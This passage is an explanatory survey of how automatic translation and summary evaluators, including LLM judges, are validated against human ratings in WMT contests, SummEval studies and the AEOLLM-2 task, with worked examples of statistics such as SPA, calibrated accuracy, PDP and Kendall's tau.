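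The 48 evaluators were nine baselines, 27 entries from contestants and 12 general-purpose language models. The organisers gave all 12 models the same prompt, without examples or a reference translation. Here are some of the results for the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Evaluator | Method | Systems: SPA (rank) | Segments: calibrated accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | general LLM, no reference | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
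| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, with reference | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 | general LLM, no reference | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini, no reference | 0.811 (3) | 0.533 (9) |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word meanings to the reference | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| COMET22 | trained on human ratings, with reference | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |

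Evaluators share a rank when the test finds no significant difference between them, so 18th here means the eighteenth group. Twenty evaluators had a higher segment score than GPT-4.1. The other general-purpose models did far worse. The second best of them on segments, Command A, scored 0.382.

Even when ranking whole systems, GPT-4.1 is useful only if the systems are far enough apart. Lavie and colleagues calculated how much two systems' average scores must differ before human raters are 80% likely to find a significant difference too. For GPT-4.1, which scored out of 100, the threshold was 6.1 points, but its own scores usually showed a statistically significant difference from 1.5 points upwards. A developer who sees a three-point gap may therefore have a significant result that human raters would not confirm.

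### What could explain the result

The organisers were surprised that simple metrics such as chrF, which dates from 2015, performed so well. They give several possible reasons: they had deliberately picked source texts that are hard to translate, the segments were paragraphs instead of sentences, so each language pair had fewer segments, and the wider choice of languages brought a wider range of translation quality.

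To check whether SPA itself was responsible, they first recomputed the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The scores hardly changed. GPT-4.1 got 0.849 again, and chrF got 0.783 instead of 0.789. The difference was that SPA separated the evaluators into 20 significance groups, and pairwise accuracy into 10.

As a second check, the organisers repeated the system-level evaluation using only systems that were unlikely to have been optimised for a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. Some developers train their systems to score well on a metric such as COMET, or use the metric to pick the best of many candidate translations. These systems then produce translations that score well on the metric, including some that people don't like, so the metric overrates the systems.

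| Evaluator | SPA, all systems | SPA, without metric-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |

COMET22 trailed chrF by 0.080 on the full set and by 0.016 on the reduced one, so the tuned systems account for most of chrF's lead. COMET22's agreement with people depends on whether the systems it judges were tuned to exploit it, and the same would presumably be true of an LLM judge that developers used as a training signal. This check covered only whole systems, so it doesn't explain the segment-level result.

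References also matter. chrF compares each translation with a reference that a professional wrote from scratch, while the 12 general-purpose models had only the source text. TASER, an entry built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.549 on segments with a reference and 0.499 without one. On systems, it scored 0.846 and 0.833. The reference therefore helped this judge mainly on single translations, where the general-purpose models were weak.

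A poor reference can also mislead a metric. In five language pairs, annotators rated the reference above every translation system, but in three others (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German) they ranked it near the middle. chrF's system-level score was 0.152 lower in the second group than in the first, and YiSi-1's was 0.163 lower. GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower, and several weaker LLM judges scored more than 0.15 higher. The groups are small and differ in more than their references, but all five metrics that only measure similarity to the reference scored at least 0.14 lower in the second group, and no other evaluator scored more than 0.05 lower.

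### Judges without the source or the translation

The contest also included two sentinel metrics, which are trained on human ratings like other learned metrics but receive only part of the input. Sentinel-src receives only the source text, not the translation it scores. Sentinel-cand receives only the translation, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. If either does well, a metric can pass the test without judging translations properly.

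In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) evaluated 26 metrics, including sentinels, on the 2024 contest's English–German data. They tried several statistics, and the ranks are in brackets below.

| Metric | Pearson, all outputs in one pool | Pearson, averaged over sources | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) | 0.482 (11) |
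| GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge | 0.282 (12) | 0.361 (7) | 0.507 (7) |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) |
| Sentinel-src | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) | 0.431 (23) |

When all outputs go into one pool, sentinel-src beats BLEU and half of the other metrics without using the translations. It has learned which source texts are difficult, and nearly every system does worse on those. Grouping by source removes this advantage completely, because the metric gives the same score to every translation of a given text. If a developer validates a judge of chatbot answers on one large pool, part of the correlation may likewise come from the judge's ability to detect hard questions. Scoring the questions alone would show how large that part is.

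Grouping does not remove sentinel-cand's advantage. It ranks sixth by calibrated accuracy, ahead of COMET-22 and GEMBA-ESA, which, unlike sentinel-cand, can check the translation against the source. In 2025 it scored 0.494 on single segments, slightly above the 0.489 of GPT-4.1, the best general-purpose LLM judge at that level. The organisers write that the sentinels rank low throughout, as they should, but that describes their place in the overall table, not sentinel-cand's segment score.

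Ties may explain some of this. Sentinel-src gives all translations of a source the same score, so its calibrated accuracy of 0.193 in 2025 implies that people tied about 19% of pairs, far fewer than in the older MQM data. ESA's slider allows finer distinctions than adding up error points. But LLM judges tend to give round numbers, which creates ties that calibration cannot break.

A rough calculation shows how much ties could lower a judge's accuracy on single translations. Suppose a judge ties 40% of pairs, about as many as GEMBA's older scores would imply, and people tie 19% at random. If the judge correctly orders three quarters of the pairs that neither ties, its accuracy is 0.40 × 0.19 + 0.60 × 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.44. A judge that never ties but is otherwise as good gets 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.61. Coarse scores would do much less harm at system level, where ties almost never occur. That matches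 the pattern for GPT-4.1 and especially Claude 4, although it does not prove that ties caused it.

Another result from the same contest supports the idea that Claude 4's scores for single translations carry more information than 0.352 suggests. Some systems had failed outright, for example by writing Serbian in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator finds translations that people scored below 10 out of 100, using the cut-off that gave that evaluator its best result. They measured this by F1, which combines the share of bad translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were bad. Averaged over six language pairs, Claude 4 scored 49%, GPT-4.1 48% and chrF 33%, while a second human annotator scored 58%. Claude 4 ranked first among the automatic evaluators on this test, although it ranked 31st at comparing two translations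 of the same text.

### Adequacy, fluency and the choice of systems

Sentinel-cand presumably succeeds by detecting clumsy or ungrammatical text. Translation researchers call the quality of the writing fluency and faithfulness to the source's meaning adequacy. Human scores usually combine the two, and whether a contest rewards fluency or adequacy depends partly on which systems take part.

Consider two invented contests with three systems each. The figures are penalty points, so lower is better.

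| | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contest: system A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| System B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| System C | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Second contest: system D | 4.0 | 3 | 7.0 |
| System E | 4.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| System F | 4.4 | 1 | 5.4 |

In the first contest, a metric that measures only adequacy ranks all three pairs as the total does, and a metric that measures only fluency gets all three wrong. In the second contest, the results are reversed because the systems differ less in adequacy. The fluency penalties and the raters' standards are the same in both. Whichever component varies more across the systems determines their ranking by total, and therefore which metrics look good.

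In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) sorted the marked errors in five MQM datasets from the 2023 and 2024 contests into adequacy and fluency errors, then ranked the systems by each. The two rankings disagreed on 26% to 33% of system pairs, and no metric can agree with both rankings on those pairs. Adequacy varied about three times as much as fluency between systems, with an average variance of 0.36 against 0.12. Ranking systems by adequacy alone reproduced the official human order on 96% of pairs, compared with 76% for fluency alone. For Japanese–Chinese, adequacy alone gave exactly the official order.

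This tilt has two possible sources. MQM and its annotators may penalise errors of meaning more heavily, which reflects a considered view of what matters in a translation, or the systems in the contest may happen to differ mostly in adequacy. To separate the two, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation within each system. Doubling every adequacy penalty would increase both by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems contributes to the tilt. When the researchers replaced the real systems with artificial ones built to differ mainly in fluency, the tilt reversed, with fluency alone matching the official order on 82% of pairs and adequacy alone on 62%.

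Whether anyone should correct for this is less clear. The 2025 study treats the part of the tilt that comes from the choice of systems as a bias and reduces it by adding artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, abandon that aim. If real translation systems do differ mostly in adequacy, a contest that reflects this has nothing to correct, and nobody knows the true mix of systems. They also found that the artificial systems distorted the evaluation. They keep the real systems and give them unequal weights, so that the user can choose the balance

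β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

The program looks for weights that produce the chosen β while staying as close to equal as possible. SPA then weights each pair of systems by the product of their two weights. Based on the variances in the 2025 study, β was between about 0.69 and 0.88 in the five datasets. A hospital that translates discharge letters might want a high β, and a publisher of novels a lower one. The method can only produce a β within the range that individual pairs of systems in the pool cover.

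### Pairwise Difference Pearson

For its 2026 contest WMT changed the segment-level statistic from calibrated accuracy to Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which Dilanni and Deutsch had proposed the year before. PDP asks whether the judge sees large differences between translations where people see large ones. To compute it:

1. Take all pairs of translations of the same source text.
2. For each pair, subtract one human score from the other, and do the same with the judge's scores.
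3. Include each pair in both orders, so that the result does not depend on which translation comes first.
4. Put the differences from all source texts together and compute a single Pearson correlation between the human and the judge's differences.

Because every difference appears once with a plus and once with a minus sign, both averages are zero and drop out of Pearson's formula. With dh for a human difference and dj for the judge's, this leaves

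PDP = Σ(dh × dj) / √(Σdh² × Σdj²)

The invented systems P, Q and R again serve as an example.

| | Human differences (P−Q, P−R, Q−R) | Judge's differences | Pearson for this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, −2 | 0.14 |
| Text 2 | 3, 5, 2 | 6, 8, 2 | 0.99 |
| Text 3 | 2, 4, 2 | 3, 6, 3 | 1.00 |

The products of the differences add up to 100, and the squared differences add up to 76 for the people and 172 for the judge, so PDP is 100/√(76 × 172) = 0.87. Averaging the three texts' separate correlations gives 0.71. PDP is higher because it gives small differences little weight, and both the people and the judge see smaller differences in the first text, where the judge does badly.

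The main reason for pooling the differences is that a separate correlation for each source text uses only one score per system, usually fewer than 30 in total, so a single outlier can determine the result. If all the translations of a text are perfect except for one with a misplaced comma, that translation's score becomes an extreme outlier and determines the text's correlation. In the pool, the misplaced comma produces only tiny differences among many larger ones. Unlike pooling the raw scores, pooling the differences never compares translations of different texts, so PDP gives sentinel-src zero.

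One problem with calibrated accuracy is that it counts every pair equally. It penalizes a metric as much for reversing two translations that differ by one minor error as for ranking a garbled translation above a flawless one. It also confines scores to a narrow range, since no metric can score below the share of pairs that human raters tied. For English–German in 2024, sentinel-src, which ties every pair, scored 0.429, BLEU scored 0.431 and the best metric scored 0.542.

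Dilanni and Deutsch offer further evidence. PDP moves sentinel-cand from 6th place to 16th. Annotators had also rated the 2023 English–German translations three times, so the researchers could enter the second and third sets as if they were metrics. These human ratings came 1st and 2nd by PDP, but only 5th and 8th by calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics.

The third result explains the other two. For each category of MQM error, the researchers built a metric that finds every error of that kind and ignores all others. Under calibrated accuracy, a metric's score depended mostly on how common its kind of error was (a Spearman correlation of 0.66, against 0.40 under PDP). Under PDP, it depended mostly on how severely people penalize that error (0.74, against 0.30 under calibrated accuracy). Switching from calibrated accuracy to PDP therefore favors metrics that detect the rarer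 serious errors over those that detect many small slips in style.

This doesn't prove that PDP is the better statistic, because nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics. The argument from sentinel-cand holds only if fluency should count for less, but someone choosing between two nearly perfect translations may care about the small slips. The repeated human ratings are stronger evidence, since it would be odd for a measure of agreement with people to rank other people's ratings fifth and eighth.

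PDP also shares Pearson's sensitivity to outliers. Pairing a garbled translation, which gets 25 MQM points, with a flawless one adds 625 to the sum of squared differences between human scores, as much as 625 pairs that differ by one minor error. In tests with artificial noise, PDP was less affected than calibrated accuracy by random errors but more affected by a single extreme score. Dilanni and Deutsch consider outliers the lesser problem because researchers can find extreme scores by inspection and cap them.

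### LLM judges in 2026

The 2026 contest covered 21 language pairs. According to the overview by WMT (2026), participants who could not process all of them were to prioritize eight, including English–Icelandic and English–Northern Sámi. The references this time were either machine translations corrected by people or translations generated and selected by a program, rather than written from scratch by people. The human ratings came from a new version of ESA, described as contrastive in the task description by WMT (2026) because annotators saw three systems' translations at once.

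*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces part of the official results for the eight priority pairs from the findings by Lavie and colleagues (2026). It adds the team's own judge, TransRubric, which uses Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to look for errors from a checklist before scoring. The PDP figures are "screen-based", which probably means they compare only translations that an annotator saw side by side.

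| Evaluator | Segments: PDP | Systems: SPA |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

The best LLM judges now lead clearly on single translations without needing a reference. *Hy-MT3* concludes that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics such as chrF, but in its own table Gemba-poly, which runs on the older Llama 3.3, scores below chrF on both measures. The advantage is limited to particular recent models.

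The evidence cannot show how much of the change since 2025 comes from better models, because other things changed too. PDP does not count a tie as a full error, which should help judges that give round scores. The references were weaker, and in 2025 weak references had hurt chrF far more than they hurt GPT-4.1. The language pairs were also different, and annotators who see three translations together may give more consistent ratings. Rescoring the 2025 judges with PDP would show how much the statistic alone contributed. GPT-4.1's 0.489 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.735 cannot be compared directly, because the first is a share of pairs and the second is a correlation.

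People also find single translations hard to compare. Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 texts, covering both Chinese to English and English to Chinese. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the team used the average of the revised scores as the standard. A version of TransRubric that averages two open-weight models agreed with this standard on 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of the ten did better than the judge, even though the standard came from their own scores.

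The team also reports that TransRubric is much more stable than people. Its scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the annotators' scores. The comparison is uneven because TransRubric's figure comes from running one judge ten times, while the annotators' figure comes from asking ten people once each and so includes differences in strictness between them.

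## Summaries: how the rated dimension and the rating scale change the figure

Translation scores usually combine accuracy and style, so researchers had to sort the marked errors to find out which of the two a metric tracked. Raters of summaries usually score each quality separately, so a judge has a separate correlation with human ratings for each quality. These correlations can differ greatly, and they also depend on the judge's rating scale.

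### The four dimensions of SummEval

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had experts rate summaries of news articles on four dimensions. Relevance is whether the summary captures the article's key points, and consistency is whether its facts match the article's. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and coherence is how well the sentences work together.

One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency to a summary that says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Another summary, which contains the phrase "camera camera camera", got 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. A judge that prefers the first summary agrees with the experts about fluency but disagrees with them about consistency.

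The rated dimension affected tau long before LLM judges. Fabbri and colleagues computed system-level tau between the experts' ratings and a range of older metrics. ROUGE-3, which counts three-word sequences shared with human-written summaries, reached 0.71 on consistency and 0.22 on coherence. A simple measure of the length of passages copied from the article reached 0.65 on consistency, the third-highest value for that dimension, but only 0.16 on coherence. Systems that copy make few factual errors, so a metric that only measures copying can correlate well with consistency ratings.

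### G-Eval and its weighted scores

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, validated one of the first LLM judges on SummEval. G-Eval rates one dimension at a time:

1. The researchers write a prompt that describes the task and defines the dimension, for example coherence from 1 to 5.
2. The language model turns this into a short list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article, comparing the summary with it and assigning a score.
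3. A program puts together the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, and ends with a form that has one blank, for the score.
4. Instead of taking the single rating that the model writes, the program weights every possible rating s by the probability p(s) that the model gives it.

score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose the model gives one summary a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely rating is 4 for both, so the summaries would tie on whole-number ratings, but their probability-weighted scores are 3.7 and 4.4.

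GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings per summary and used their average. The average is a multiple of 0.05, so there are 81 possible scores from 1 to 5 instead of five. This makes ties rare, except where the model gives the same rating almost every time.

The table gives tau for each dimension, computed within each article and then averaged. UniEval is a smaller model trained for evaluation, and ROUGE-1 counts shared words.

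| Judge or metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-4, weighted | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4, unweighted | 0.472 | 0.459 | 0.473 | 0.444 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.335 | 0.318 | 0.347 | 0.293 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5, unweighted | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.323 | 0.288 |
| UniEval | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.094 | 0.252 |

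With GPT-4, weighting lowered tau but raised Spearman's correlation on all four dimensions. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower tau to ties. Unweighted ratings are whole numbers, so many pairs tie, and in their view the higher tau of these ratings does not mean a better judge.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose people tie none of 100 pairs, while a judge's whole-number ratings tie 40, order 48 correctly and reverse 12. Tau-b is then (48 − 12)/√(100 × 60) = 0.46. If weighted scores break the 40 ties, ordering 24 of them correctly and 16 incorrectly, the judge agrees with people on 72 pairs instead of 48, but tau-b falls to (72 − 28)/100 = 0.44. To keep tau-b from falling, the judge would have to order about 63% of the previously tied pairs correctly, and these are the pairs that are hardest for it to order.

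For picking the best of several summaries, the weighted scores in this example are clearly better, because they order 60% of the close pairs correctly, which is better than chance. Weighting does not always lower tau. With GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were available, it raised tau on every dimension except consistency.

### What an average over dimensions hides

Papers often average the four figures, but an average doesn't show how the results differ by dimension. GPT-4's weighted scores lead UniEval by only 0.015 on coherence but by 0.108 on relevance, so switching to GPT-4 gains almost nothing for judging coherence. Liu and colleagues also misprint the average for the weighted GPT-4 scores as 0.418, when the mean of their four figures is 0.443. UniEval's printed average of 0.377 is correct, so the table understates G-Eval's average lead.

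The best prompt can also differ between dimensions. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tried several prompts with ChatGPT on SummEval. Compared with G-Eval's prompt, asking the model to analyse the summary before rating it raised tau on coherence from 0.359 to 0.476 but lowered tau on relevance from 0.327 to 0.305.

An average can hide that a judge's ratings on one dimension are unreliable. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In this study, each summary takes the place of a student, and each wording of the prompt takes the place of a question. Every judge got the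 original prompt and three variants, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

In their model, each summary has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that a prompt leads to a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

The threshold b_k is the quality at which a summary has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher, and a is how sharply the prompt separates good summaries from bad ones. After fitting the model, the researchers calculate marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between summaries rather than estimation error. They treat 0.7 as the minimum.

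The last column of the table shows how far the judge's distribution of estimated quality on consistency is from the human distribution. A value of 0 means the two are identical.

| Judge | Reliability: relevance | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency | Consistency: distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
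| Llama 4 Scout | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Four of the seven judges fall below the minimum on consistency, but none does on any other dimension. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 0.81 over the four dimensions, which would pass easily. Choi and colleagues describe reliability on SummEval as consistently high, from 0.81 to 0.94, but five of the seven consistency figures are below that range. These figures may be low because most of the summaries contain no factual error, so a judge gives nearly all of them top marks and there is little variation from which to estimate their quality.

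On consistency, the least reliable judge has the score distribution closest to the human one, and the most reliable judges have the distributions furthest from it. Neither reliability nor closeness to the human distribution replaces a correlation, because a judge can be reliably wrong, and it can match the human distribution while giving the high scores to the wrong summaries. Choi and colleagues compared ratings item by item, on text tasks that included dialogue and chatbot answers as well as summaries, and found Pearson correlations of 0.2 to 0.5.

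### A coherence score that follows fluency

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, checked whether G-Eval's coherence scores measure coherence by correlating them with human ratings of other dimensions as well as coherence. The correlations are system-level taus.

| G-Eval score (GPT-4) | Human dimension | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Coherence | 0.65 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 0.75 |
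| Coherence | Relevance | 0.75 |
| Fluency | Fluency | 0.60 |

G-Eval's coherence score correlates more strongly with human fluency ratings than with human coherence ratings. It also correlates with human fluency ratings more strongly than G-Eval's fluency score does. Without these comparisons, 0.65 would have looked like a good result for a coherence judge.

Psychologists test for this with two requirements. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same quality to correlate strongly. Discriminant validity, which Xiao and colleagues call divergent validity, requires measures of different qualities to correlate less. G-Eval's coherence score meets the requirement for convergent validity but not the one for discriminant validity.

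Xiao and colleagues count 17 systems, probably because the experts also rated the human-written reference summaries. That makes 136 pairs of systems, so if there are no ties, the gap between 0.65 and 0.75 in tau comes from only about seven pairs. With a difference of so few pairs, it is safer to conclude that the score does not separate fluency from coherence than that it measures fluency better. G-Eval's scores for different dimensions also correlated with each other, often above 0.70.

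This may be because GPT-4 forms a general impression of a summary and gives it similar marks whichever dimension the prompt asks about. Or the systems that write coherent summaries may also write fluent ones, in which case even a perfect judge's coherence scores would correlate with fluency ratings. The choice of systems had a similar effect on translation metrics.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the three experts with one another to see how much the dimensions overlap for human raters. The next table shows the averages of these system-level taus.

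| Comparison | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Coherence, two different experts | 0.76 |
| Relevance, two different experts | 0.76 |
| Consistency, two different experts | 0.74 |
| Fluency, two different experts | 0.52 |
| Coherence and relevance, same expert | 0.67 |
| Fluency and relevance, same expert | 0.55 |
| Coherence and fluency, same expert | 0.39 |

The experts' coherence and relevance ratings overlap heavily, and Xiao and colleagues warn that any judge validated on them will have the same problem. They suggest revising the definitions or annotation guidelines, or choosing test data in which the dimensions vary separately. Fluency has a different problem. An expert's fluency ratings agree slightly better with that expert's relevance ratings than with another expert's fluency ratings. A tau of 0.60 for G-Eval's fluency score is therefore about the same as the tau between two experts.

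The experts' ratings of coherence and fluency, however, are fairly distinct, with a correlation of 0.39. G-Eval's scores for the two overlap much more, so the choice of systems can't be the whole explanation.

A general impression of quality may be enough to rank systems, but a developer who wants to know why a system ranks low needs a separate score for each dimension. That developer may prefer a metric that responds to only one dimension, even if its correlation is slightly lower. Xiao and colleagues give the example of SummaQA, a metric that checks whether a program can answer questions about the article from the summary. In Fabbri and colleagues' figures, its tau is 0.60 for consistency and 0.12 for coherence.

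G-Eval's scores may also depend on who wrote the summary. Liu and colleagues had it score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that annotators had already compared. On average, it scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher, even in the group where the annotators preferred the human ones. The annotators hardly agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so their preferences are a poor standard, which weakens the evidence of bias. But a correlation on SummEval could not have revealed such a bias, because the systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019 and none is a modern language model.

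### Three points or five

Chiang and Lee also examined G-Eval's released prompts. The fluency prompt uses a scale of 1 to 3, whereas people rated fluency in SummEval from 1 to 5. The prompt's criteria also differ from the human raters' criteria.

A change of unit affects neither tau nor Pearson's correlation, but a scale with three grades produces more ties than one with five. If a judge uses three grades equally often, about a third of all pairs are tied. Even if the judge never reverses the human ordering of a pair, and the human ratings have no ties, its tau-b cannot exceed √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. With five grades used equally often, the limit is √(4/5) ≈ 0.89. Averaging 20 ratings, as G-Eval does, removes most of these ties.

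Averaging cannot correct for the wrong criteria, though. Chiang and Lee found that the mismatch in scale and criteria significantly lowered the Pearson correlation when ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it. They suspect that the model then sticks more closely to the criteria in its prompt. If so, the wrong criteria would lower the correlation more for judges that follow instructions better.

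They also found that the released fluency ratings came from a prompt without the generated evaluation steps, although the prompts for the other three dimensions included them. When they recalculated the correlations from the released GPT-4 replies and code, they got different values from the published ones.

| G-Eval with GPT-4, tau | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
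| As published | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| Recalculated by Chiang and Lee | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 |

Tau changes little except on relevance. The figures for coherence and fluency are nearly identical, but the scale and method differed, so they do not show that GPT-4 judges the two equally well.

The SummEval prompt that Choi and colleagues print in their 2026 study contains a similar mistake. It gives the rating scale as 1 (worst) to 3 (best), then as 1 to 5 a few lines later. Choi and colleagues do not report which instruction the judges followed.

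The same researchers tested the effect of the scale directly on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversational replies. The reliability of the seven judges' naturalness ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale, from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale, and from 0.81 to 0.95 on a seven-point scale. Five points therefore seem better than three for these judges, and seven no better than five. These figures measure only how consistently the judges rate, not whether they agree with people.

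### Per article or over the whole dataset

Studies of summaries also differ in whether they compute the correlation within each article or over the whole dataset. In the same table, Chiang and Lee report Pearson correlations computed over all 1,600 summaries, because their significance test needs a single coefficient, and tau computed within each article, as in most earlier papers. Their Pearson correlation of 0.450 and tau of 0.359 for the same judge therefore differ in grouping as well as in formula.

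Their figures for groundedness, which is whether a reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation, suggest that the choice of grouping matters for Pearson. They still consider it fairly harmless, because the two methods gave highly correlated results on Topical-Chat.

| Prompt for ChatGPT | Pearson, whole dataset | Pearson, per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, with evaluation steps | 0.311 | 0.685 |
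| Score only | 0.358 | 0.666 |
| Free answer | 0.563 | 0.747 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.580 | 0.771 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The first judge's correlation more than doubles when the grouping changes. In the last row the two values are identical, as they are for this prompt on the other three dimensions. Most likely, the per-conversation figures ended up in the whole-dataset table by mistake. In the per-conversation column, where all the figures are comparable, two other prompts do better on groundedness than analysing first. Anyone who reads only the whole-dataset table would conclude that analysing first is by far the best.

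Gao and colleagues complain that some studies do not clearly describe which correlation they computed, especially how they grouped the scores. Readers who compare figures from two such studies cannot tell whether the judges differ or only the grouping does.

### Score granularity

Judges also differ in how many distinct scores they can give, which Gao and colleagues call score granularity. Three experts who each rate from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different averages, so the human scores in SummEval have a granularity of 13. A judge that gives one rating from 1 to 5 has a granularity of 5, and one that averages ten such ratings has a granularity of 41.

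One study used three OpenAI models on SummEval and a set of translations, varied the number of ratings per output from one to ten, and recomputed the correlations each time. Most correlations rose as the number of ratings, and so the granularity of the scores, increased. Those that used Kendall's tau or compared system averages hardly changed. Simulated data gave similar results.

Tau has an advantage over Pearson correlation when comparing judges from different papers. If one team took a single rating per summary and another averaged ten, a difference in tau is less likely to come from the number of ratings than a difference in Pearson is.

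Gao and colleagues do not count it in tau's favour, however. They expected agreement to rise until the judge's scores were as fine-grained as the human ones, since a judge with only five possible scores cannot express all the differences that people see, but tau did not show this improvement. Based on the calculation for G-Eval, the reason may be that splitting ties adds correctly ordered pairs but also adds reversed ones and removes the advantage that tau-b gives to a judge that ties, so the gains and losses can roughly cancel out. A developer deciding whether ten ratings are worth ten times the cost should therefore not rely on tau alone.

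Tau was also the worst of the three coefficients at distinguishing between evaluators. As with ranking consistency, it was weak mainly on system averages, where the p-value for the difference between two evaluators averaged 0.381 with tau and 0.136 with Pearson (lower is better).

### AEOLLM-2 and weights that change with the question

SummEval does not specify how to combine its dimensions into a single score. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for automatic evaluators that does specify the weights, which vary by question. Contestants scored long research reports on 40 questions. Four AI research systems each answered four versions of every question, giving 16 reports per question. Some versions were designed to produce thin or one-sided reports.

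Each report has scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The overall score is a weighted average:

overall = Σ(weight × score) / Σ weights

The organisers apply the same weights to the human scores and the contestant's scores. They then compute tau-b within each question and average the values across questions.

The weights can decide whether a judge looks perfect or useless. In this invented example, people score three reports as follows.

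| Report | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Suppose a judge gives the same scores for the first three dimensions but cannot judge readability and gives every report a 7 on that dimension. Suppose also that these scores occur on two questions with different weights.

| Weights, in the order of the columns | Human overall (X, Y, Z) | Judge's overall (X, Y, Z) | Tau |
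|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 7.8, 6.6, 5.8 | 8.1, 6.7, 5.6 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 5.5, 6.3, 7.8 | 7.3, 6.9, 6.6 | −1 |

Weighting readability more heavily reverses the human ranking but not the judge's. A second judge that scored readability perfectly and gave a 7 for everything else would get a tau of −1 on the first question and 1 on the second. Which judge scores higher overall depends on how many questions weight readability heavily.

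The real results are less extreme, but the way of combining dimensions still affects the ranking. The first four rows show contestants, and the last shows a general model that the organisers ran for comparison.

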